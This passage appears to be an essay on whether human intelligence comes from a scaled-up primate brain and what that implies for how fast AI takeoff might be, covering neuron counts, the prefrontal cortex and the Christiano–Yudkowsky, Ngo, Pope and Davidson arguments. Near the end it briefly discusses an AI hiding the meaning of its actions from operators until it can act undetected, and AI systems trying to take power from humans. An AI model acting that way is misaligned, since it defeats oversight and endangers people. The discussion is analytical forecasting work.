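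Estimates for humans also depend on the counting method. *Length of the Neurogenic Period* cites estimates for the human cortex that range from 16 billion to 21–26 billion neurons. The higher figures come from stereology, so they are the fairer comparison for the pilot whale. Using them, the whale has 1.4 to 1.8 times as many cortical neurons as a human, a smaller gap than with the 16 billion figure.

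Even so, the number of cortical neurons seems to matter. Evan MacLean, an evolutionary anthropologist, and many colleagues tested self-control in 36 species, for example by seeing whether an animal would reach around a transparent barrier to get food. Absolute brain volume predicted their scores best, but some birds did better than primates with brains five times larger. In 2017 Herculano-Houzel found that the number of neurons in the cortex or pallium predicted the scores about as well and explained the birds' success. A Eurasian jay has nearly 530 million neurons in its pallium, although its brain is smaller than a walnut. These tests are better evidence than AI Impacts' survey of birds and monkeys, because they measured what the animals did. But self-control is only one ability, and the scores were widely scattered.

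### Packing density and signal speed

Dicke and Roth (2015), whom Alexander quoted on why whale and elephant brains process less information, concluded that no single number best accounts for differences in intelligence among mammals. The best fit combined the number of cortical neurons with their packing density, the distance between them and the speed at which their axons conduct signals. The densities above imply that neighbouring neurons are about 1.8 times as far apart in an elephant's cortex as in a human's.

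The distance between neurons and the speed of their signals affect how neurons work together rather than how many there are, although dense packing also leaves room for more neurons. Both help explain why humans outperform elephants, and perhaps whales. They explain less about the gap between humans and other primates, because the human cortex is about as dense as expected for a primate. Signal speed may explain more of that gap than density does. Scientific American's *Animal Intelligence and the Evolution of the Human Mind* reports that nerves in the human brain have thicker insulation than those of other species, which lets signals travel faster.

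### The dispute about the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is important for planning and reasoning. A larger one in humans than primate trends predict would support the architecture explanation. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review, gives early measurements in which the region covered 29% of the cortical surface in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus monkeys. But *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates.

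Much of the disagreement is about where the prefrontal cortex ends. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* counts only the cortex in front of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and puts 7.6% of human cortical neurons there. In *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018) objected to this boundary. They scanned the brains of humans, chimpanzees and macaques and drew the boundary according to cell structure and function.

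With these boundaries, Donahue and colleagues found that the prefrontal share of grey matter was up to 1.9 times as large in humans as in macaques and 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees. For the white matter underneath, the ratios were 2.4 and 1.7. A wider boundary also greatly increases the neuron count. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, another review, cites data that imply about 29% of human cortical neurons are prefrontal, but that figure includes neurons in areas that help plan movement. To settle the matter, researchers would need to count neurons within the same boundaries in several species.

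The human prefrontal cortex has more neurons than a chimpanzee's in absolute terms. Even 8% of the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex is about 1.3 billion, more than twice as many as 8% of a chimpanzee's cortical neurons. It is unclear whether the region's share of neurons grew. There is stronger evidence for extra white matter, which suggests a change in how the region connects with the rest of the brain. The anthropologist Chet Sherwood also reports in Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special* that humans have more of some long-range connections among the areas involved in abstract thinking.

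Growth was clearly uneven elsewhere in the cortex. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, Broca's area, which is important for speech, is six times as large in humans as the corresponding area in chimpanzees, while the primary areas for vision, touch and movement are similar in size. This looks more like selective growth than uniform enlargement.

### Genes and cells

Some genetic differences may have increased the number of neurons. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes that extra copies of a DNA sequence that codes for part of a protein drove the growth in neuron number across monkeys, apes and humans. That would fit the scale explanation well, since humans would have more copies of something that other primates also have. But this is a hypothesis, and a gene that makes a brain larger could also change how it works.

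Other differences affect what each neuron can do. *What single neurons can tell us* reports that dendrites, the branches that receive signals, form more robust networks in the human cortex than in the chimpanzee cortex. Human prefrontal neurons also have more spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many signals arrive. A neuron with more branches and spines can combine more inputs, so two brains with equal neuron counts could still differ in ability.

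Differences among people suggest that such features matter. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* links higher IQ to more complex dendrites and faster electrical signals. But cell features explain less than half of the variation in IQ. Herculano-Houzel also warned that relationships across species need not hold among individuals, and those found among individuals may equally fail to hold across species. The comparison with chimpanzees is more relevant to human uniqueness, but nobody yet knows how much of the difference in ability comes from the extra branches.

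### Whether bigger primate brains are for thinking

Brains also regulate the body, process sensory information and control movement. If large brains mainly serve these functions, the link between brain size and cognition could be a side effect. Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, using data on varying sets of primate species. They had measures of four functions: sensing, movement, cognition and bodily regulation, for which they used body size.

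The study's main models used brain size to predict body size, sensing, movement and cognition, while allowing for the resemblance between closely related species. Brain size strongly predicted body size, and its links with the other three were only somewhat weaker and similar to one another. A path analysis, which tests possible chains of influence among the measures, suggested that body size separately affects brain size, which in turn predicts sensing, movement and cognition with nearly equal strength.

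Brain size therefore remained linked to cognition, but primates with big brains also tend to have more complex senses and movements. So brain size alone cannot show that evolution enlarged their brains for thinking. The models also used brain size rather than neuron counts, so they don't directly test the claim about cortical neurons.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that sensing and movement are parts of cognition, not confounding factors. A macaque's primary visual area is 51% of the size of a human's, while the visual areas that process its output are only 14% of the human size. Those later areas also contribute to attention, working memory and arithmetic, so it is hard to separate seeing from thinking. If Barton and Barrett are right, a count of all the neurons in a brain will miss much of what evolved.

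Other recent studies connect primate brains with practical demands. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025) found that, across 95 living and fossil species, those with relatively longer thumbs tended to have larger brains, and that humans fit the pattern despite their very long thumbs. Kay, Organ and colleagues (2026), in *Fossil evidence favors a role for vision in the modular evolution*, used digital casts of the inside of skulls to show that the neocortex grew in parallel in several primate lineages. The Duke Lemur Center says the findings tie the large brains of monkeys and apes to sharp eyesight, rather than to selection for a larger frontal cortex on its own. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, links brain growth to living in large groups for protection from predators, and argues that human ancestors followed a similar path. These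 findings fit AI Impacts' point that evolution was not selecting for skills such as physics.

### How well "scaled-up primate brain" fits

The phrase describes the total number of neurons in a human brain well, but it describes the brain's organisation less well. The commenter who recommended Herculano-Houzel's work to Zhu went too far in writing that every region falls on the primate trend, because her 2009 comparison divided the brain into only three parts, the cortex, the cerebellum and the rest. She also allowed that the relative sizes of particular areas and the amount of white matter may contribute to human thought, along with the number of neurons.

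Her work suggests why other apes did not simply grow more neurons. In *In the Light of Evolution*, she estimated that each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day. Modern humans have about 60 billion more neurons than an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain, and these would need about 360 kilocalories a day, which apes would struggle to get from raw food. Cooking may have removed that limit by making food quicker to eat and increasing the usable energy in it. On this account, human ancestors needed a better food supply more than a new brain design.

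Using skull sizes and the primate rule, Herculano-Houzel estimated that *Homo erectus* had 62 billion neurons and that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had between 76 and 90 billion, a range that includes the modern human average. Total neuron count cannot explain why modern humans have full language if Neanderthals lacked it, as Zhu supposed for illustration, but it could if Neanderthals had it too.

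Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas have about three times as many as baboons. Only the step to humans led to writing and cities. Herculano-Houzel suggested that cognitive ability might grow exponentially with the number of neurons or show a threshold effect, but she had no measurements of either. A modest change in wiring or the growth of cumulative culture could explain the same pattern. The counts therefore only partly support Zhu's conclusion that human brains have little extra innate complexity. The number of neurons in the human brain is unexceptional for a primate brain of its size, but the counts don't establish that the additional neurons were enough to produce human abilities.

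## From brains to AI: the takeoff debate since 2020

One of Zhu's readers separated three questions, which were how much human brains differ from other brains, how much that difference matters, and how much improvements in architecture matter for AI. Humans can do far more than chimpanzees, so the less their brains differ, the smaller the change that produced the extra ability, and the easier it may be for AI developers to find a similar one. The reader worried that people would instead take Zhu's essay as evidence that AI will not make a great leap.

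This reasoning applies whether scale or architecture explains the change. A moderately bigger AI system could be far more capable than its predecessor under the scale explanation, and a modest change to how a system learns could have the same effect under the architecture explanation.

It does assume that the change in the brain was the main cause of the leap in human abilities. Someone replied that language could matter enormously without any important change in architecture, if people learn it with general abilities and grow up in a culture that gives them good material. Much of the later debate is about whether the leap happened inside human brains or in the culture around them.

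### What evolution selected for

The best-known reply to the chimpanzee argument, Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), predates Zhu's essay. Christiano expected AI to transform the world gradually, because someone will build a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI first, and that version will already have large effects. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, since their brains are only slightly different from ours and they have had almost no effect on the world.

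Christiano answered that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture, so simple changes might make them much better at all three. AI Impacts made a similar point about hominids, but Christiano also explained why evolution might miss such changes. Natural selection does not favor skills that would help only an animal's distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a lot. AI developers want useful systems from the start, so usefulness should improve more steadily.

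Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. Even a four-year doubling would be much faster than any in the historical figures that the *Takeoff speeds report* uses, where the fastest took 15 years.

Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's post in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that evolution never selected anyone for building nuclear plants, but thought this made the human case more striking, because brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people were general enough for nuclear engineering. He argued that natural selection had time to add only a modest number of genes, so some small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must open up many fields at once. AI developers could come across something similar.

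Yudkowsky also called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance. The reply gives a reason why AI might develop differently from human intelligence, but it doesn't show that AI will develop smoothly. The criticism is fair, although Christiano can point out that most technologies improve without large jumps. Yudkowsky's own argument also has a gap, because the small addition may have made people better at learning from one another rather than making each person a much better thinker.

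### Ngo's test

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, named Christiano's reply the "changing selection pressures argument" in 2020. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo reduced it to two questions and gave a rough probability that the answer to each is yes:

- Are there simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture? (50%)
- Will people continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems? (30%)

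Christiano's argument requires both that simple changes would have helped chimpanzees and that AI developers won't overlook such changes for long. If no simple change would have helped chimpanzees, evolution hadn't missed anything, and abrupt gains may be a feature of intelligence itself. If developers do overlook simple changes for long periods, AI could jump forward when someone finds one.

Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. The one that best fits Christiano's view is that evolution did not select for cultural skills directly, and Ngo gave it a 45% chance of being the most important. An individual with a slight gift for language may gain nothing from it without listeners who have some reason to trust the speaker. But Ngo noted that chimpanzees and other animals evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles, probably starting among relatives.

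Ngo gave 40% to the explanation that advanced cultural skills are not very useful until an animal's other abilities are close to human level. Because copying errors compound, as Laland argued, a small improvement in memory or attention could make culture much more valuable. Ngo gave the remaining 15% to the explanation that cultural skills are too complex for animals without near-human abilities. Both explanations would favour a fast takeoff, because AI systems might also gain important skills rapidly once they had the prerequisites.

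Readers struggled to agree on what counted as a "simple change". Ngo later suggested defining it as one that about 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for early forms of culture could produce. He leaned slightly towards thinking that monkeys bred for progress towards a technological civilisation would still advance abruptly. One commenter disagreed and gave the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra. Years of physics make the algebra easy to learn, so a record of algebra skill alone would show a sudden jump. That jump is weak evidence of how someone who had studied algebra from the beginning would progress.

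Another reader multiplied Ngo's two probabilities, 0.5 and 0.3, to get a 15% chance that the answer to both questions is yes. That leaves an 85% chance that Christiano's argument fails, yet Ngo had become only slightly more confident in a very fast takeoff. Ngo explained that after several layers of argument, people are less likely to still be discussing the right thing, and they have left out most other considerations. The multiplication also treats the questions as independent, while Ngo thought they were closely connected. And even if Christiano's argument fails, that only restores chimpanzees as evidence, and this evidence may not be strong.

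Ngo's doubts about AI developers have some historical support. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of such networks. Training now determines most of what happens inside an AI system, so developers may not understand the system well enough to notice what is missing. If a missing idea works better with more computing power, discovering it late will also cause a bigger jump in AI capabilities.

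But Ngo also gave a good reason to expect smoother progress. People can fill the gaps in an AI system's abilities, so it can be useful while it is still bad at parts of a job. An animal in the wild has to do everything well enough to survive. AI therefore has many more useful intermediate stages than evolution did.

### If the leap came from culture

The philosopher Magnus Vinding put more weight on culture. In his June 2020 essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, he argued that most of the gap in knowledge and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans opened between the time of early humans and today, long after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Early humans could presumably have learned modern mathematics, but nobody could teach it to them. Knowledge and tools then improved each other over thousands of years, across networks of people.

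Vinding also thought the leap could not happen again. Humans went from no science to extensive science, and from no stored knowledge to libraries. AI can extend both, but nobody can create them from nothing a second time. Vinding concluded that improving a single machine's "brain" was unlikely to have effects comparable to all of human history.

The point about timing is strong, because achievements grew enormously while brains changed little. The claim that the leap cannot be repeated is weaker, because people without science could not have known they lacked it, and we may be missing something just as important. AI systems also start with much of human culture in their training data, so they don't have to spend thousands of years building it.

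Vinding used chess to argue that human abilities cover a wider range than people tend to assume. Computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997. For Go, however, the *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that a system would need 10 to 1,000 times more training computation to go from intermediate amateur to the best human level. AI could cross the human range slowly in some fields and quickly in others.

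The AI researcher Quintin Pope attributed the human leap to culture, which let people pass on much more of what they learned. Other animals learn throughout their lives, but almost all of that learning is lost when they die, and the next generation inherits little besides genes. Pope assumed that a brain updates itself twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000 of what people learned, knowledge would accumulate about 100,000 times faster than it could through genetic evolution.

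On this account, brains could have improved smoothly all along, with little visible effect until people could pass on what they learned. AI developers have no comparable source of sudden gains, because they already use most of their computing power to train large models directly, rather than on billions of learning steps that they then throw away. Pope's numbers are very rough, and it isn't clear that a change in a brain can be compared with a change in a genome. But the difference he estimates is so large that his argument would hold even if the numbers were off by a factor of a hundred or more.

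Pope's argument is less convincing for what AI systems learn after training. If a system solves a difficult problem for one user and retains nothing, some learning is wasted. A method for preserving and sharing that learning could produce rapid gains, though probably much smaller than those culture brought to humans. Pope accepted that takeoff could be fast if AI systems began to do AI research or gather their own training data, but saw no reason to expect a fast takeoff to resemble human evolution.

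### The three-times calculation

If brain size did matter greatly, the comparison with chimpanzees can give a rough estimate of how long takeoff might last. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published one on 23 January 2023 in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. He measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to AI that could do all of them, giving more weight to tasks that earn people more money.

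The calculation starts from the estimate that human brains have about three times as many synapses, the connections between neurons, as chimpanzee brains. If chimpanzees could not do 20% of human cognitive work even had evolution selected them for it, tripling the size of an AI model might be enough to take it from below 20% of that work to 100%. Under a rule called Chinchilla scaling, developers make the best use of computing power by increasing training data in proportion to model size. A model three times larger would get three times the data, so training it would take 3 × 3, or 9, times the computation, which Davidson rounded to 10.

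That is a small gap. Davidson expected effective computation, which also counts improvements in algorithms, to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. The table shows how long it would take to cross two gaps at those rates, the larger of which was Davidson's overall best guess.

| Increase needed | At 5 times a year | At 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 1.4 years | 6 months |
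| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 2 years |

The 9-times result assumes that scale explains the whole difference between humans and chimpanzees. If human brains also learn more efficiently, tripling a model's size will not reproduce all of it. Davidson's full report allows for another factor of three from better "software" in the brain. Together the two factors are equivalent to making a model about ten times larger, which would need roughly 100 times the computation. However, the 9-times result also assumes three times the data, while humans spend at most about twice as long learning as chimpanzees do, so the model might gain more from its extra size than humans did.

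The most doubtful assumption is that chimpanzees, humans and AI systems all lie on a single scale of ability. A calculator multiplies better than any person but can do almost nothing else. Likewise, AI could become able to do 20% of tasks by being extremely good at some kinds of work, and still be far from doing the rest. The *Takeoff speeds report* says the chimpanzee comparison underestimates the gap for this reason.

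The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of animal. Rat brains have about a hundredth as many synapses as human brains. If rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks after the right selection, which Davidson thought was not crazy, the gap would be a factor of between 10,000 and 1 million. The method's estimates therefore range from 10 to 1 million, which is too wide to be very informative, and Davidson rightly gave it less weight than most of the other evidence.

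The larger overall estimate still allowed for a short takeoff. Davidson gave a 50% chance that it would last less than three years and a 25% chance of less than one. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Scott Alexander compared this to skiing down Mount Everest, which can be gradual, continuous and terrifyingly fast.

### The threshold argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a different argument based on chimpanzees in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* compares intelligence to nuclear fission. The reaction in a pile of uranium dies out if each neutron leads to slightly less than one new neutron on average, and runs away if each leads to slightly more than one. Adding a little uranium can turn the first case into the second, although the underlying physics stays the same.

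They think the human case shows at least one such threshold effect in intelligence. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, but human brains are three or four times larger and wired somewhat differently. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet a huge gap in ability opened quickly by evolutionary standards. Nobody knows what took humans over the threshold, so we can't tell how close AI is to one.

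This shows that gradual causes can have abrupt effects, but not that AI has a threshold ahead of it. The paper concedes that language and science may not work as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. It suggests other candidates, such as better long-term memory or AI systems that build better AI systems.

Their figures also count against the simplest version of the argument, in which tripling a system's size is enough. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. An unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion, about 1,200 times as many, or more than six triplings in four years. The models improved greatly, but no single tripling produced anything like the step from chimpanzees to humans. A threshold could still lie at a larger size, or depend on an ability that these models lacked.

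### The record of AI progress

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI progress looks smooth by some measures. They cite METR, an organisation that tracks how well AI systems complete long tasks. Its results had roughly followed an exponential curve for a few years. Such a curve fits Christiano's and Pope's expectations better than it fits the idea of a sudden leap, but it can still leave people little time to react. If bacteria in a dish double every hour, the colony takes a day or two to become visible and then covers the dish within hours.

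Progress on single tasks has sometimes been more abrupt. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It added little to earlier AI technology, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. This supports the view that small technical changes can have large effects, but the jump was in one game rather than in general ability.

Smooth progress so far is only weak evidence against a future threshold. Yudkowsky pointed out that the first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical, so there may be very little warning before an AI system crosses such a threshold.

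A broad measure of AI's abilities can also rise smoothly while what AI does in the world changes abruptly, because a particular outcome may depend on only one of those abilities. Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It has good reason to wait, because the operators would probably catch it. An AI that can hide everything may act immediately, though the improvement might barely change its test scores.

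Economic effects can be abrupt for more ordinary reasons. The tasks within a job depend on one another, and reorganising a business around an AI that can do only some of them often takes years. Companies may therefore make little use of AI until it can do nearly the whole job, then adopt it quickly. Delays can also make the effects more gradual than the progress in ability. Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do them all. Businesses might then need about ten years to put the systems to work across nearly the whole economy, if the systems reliably did what people wanted. Otherwise, the systems' impact could rise very suddenly once they tried to take power from humans.

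Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff avoids some of these problems because it uses world output instead of test scores. World output has not yet doubled within four years, let alone one, so it is too early to tell whether takeoff will be slow by this definition. Yudkowsky doubts that world output would give any warning, because he expects economic growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI powerful enough to end human control appears.
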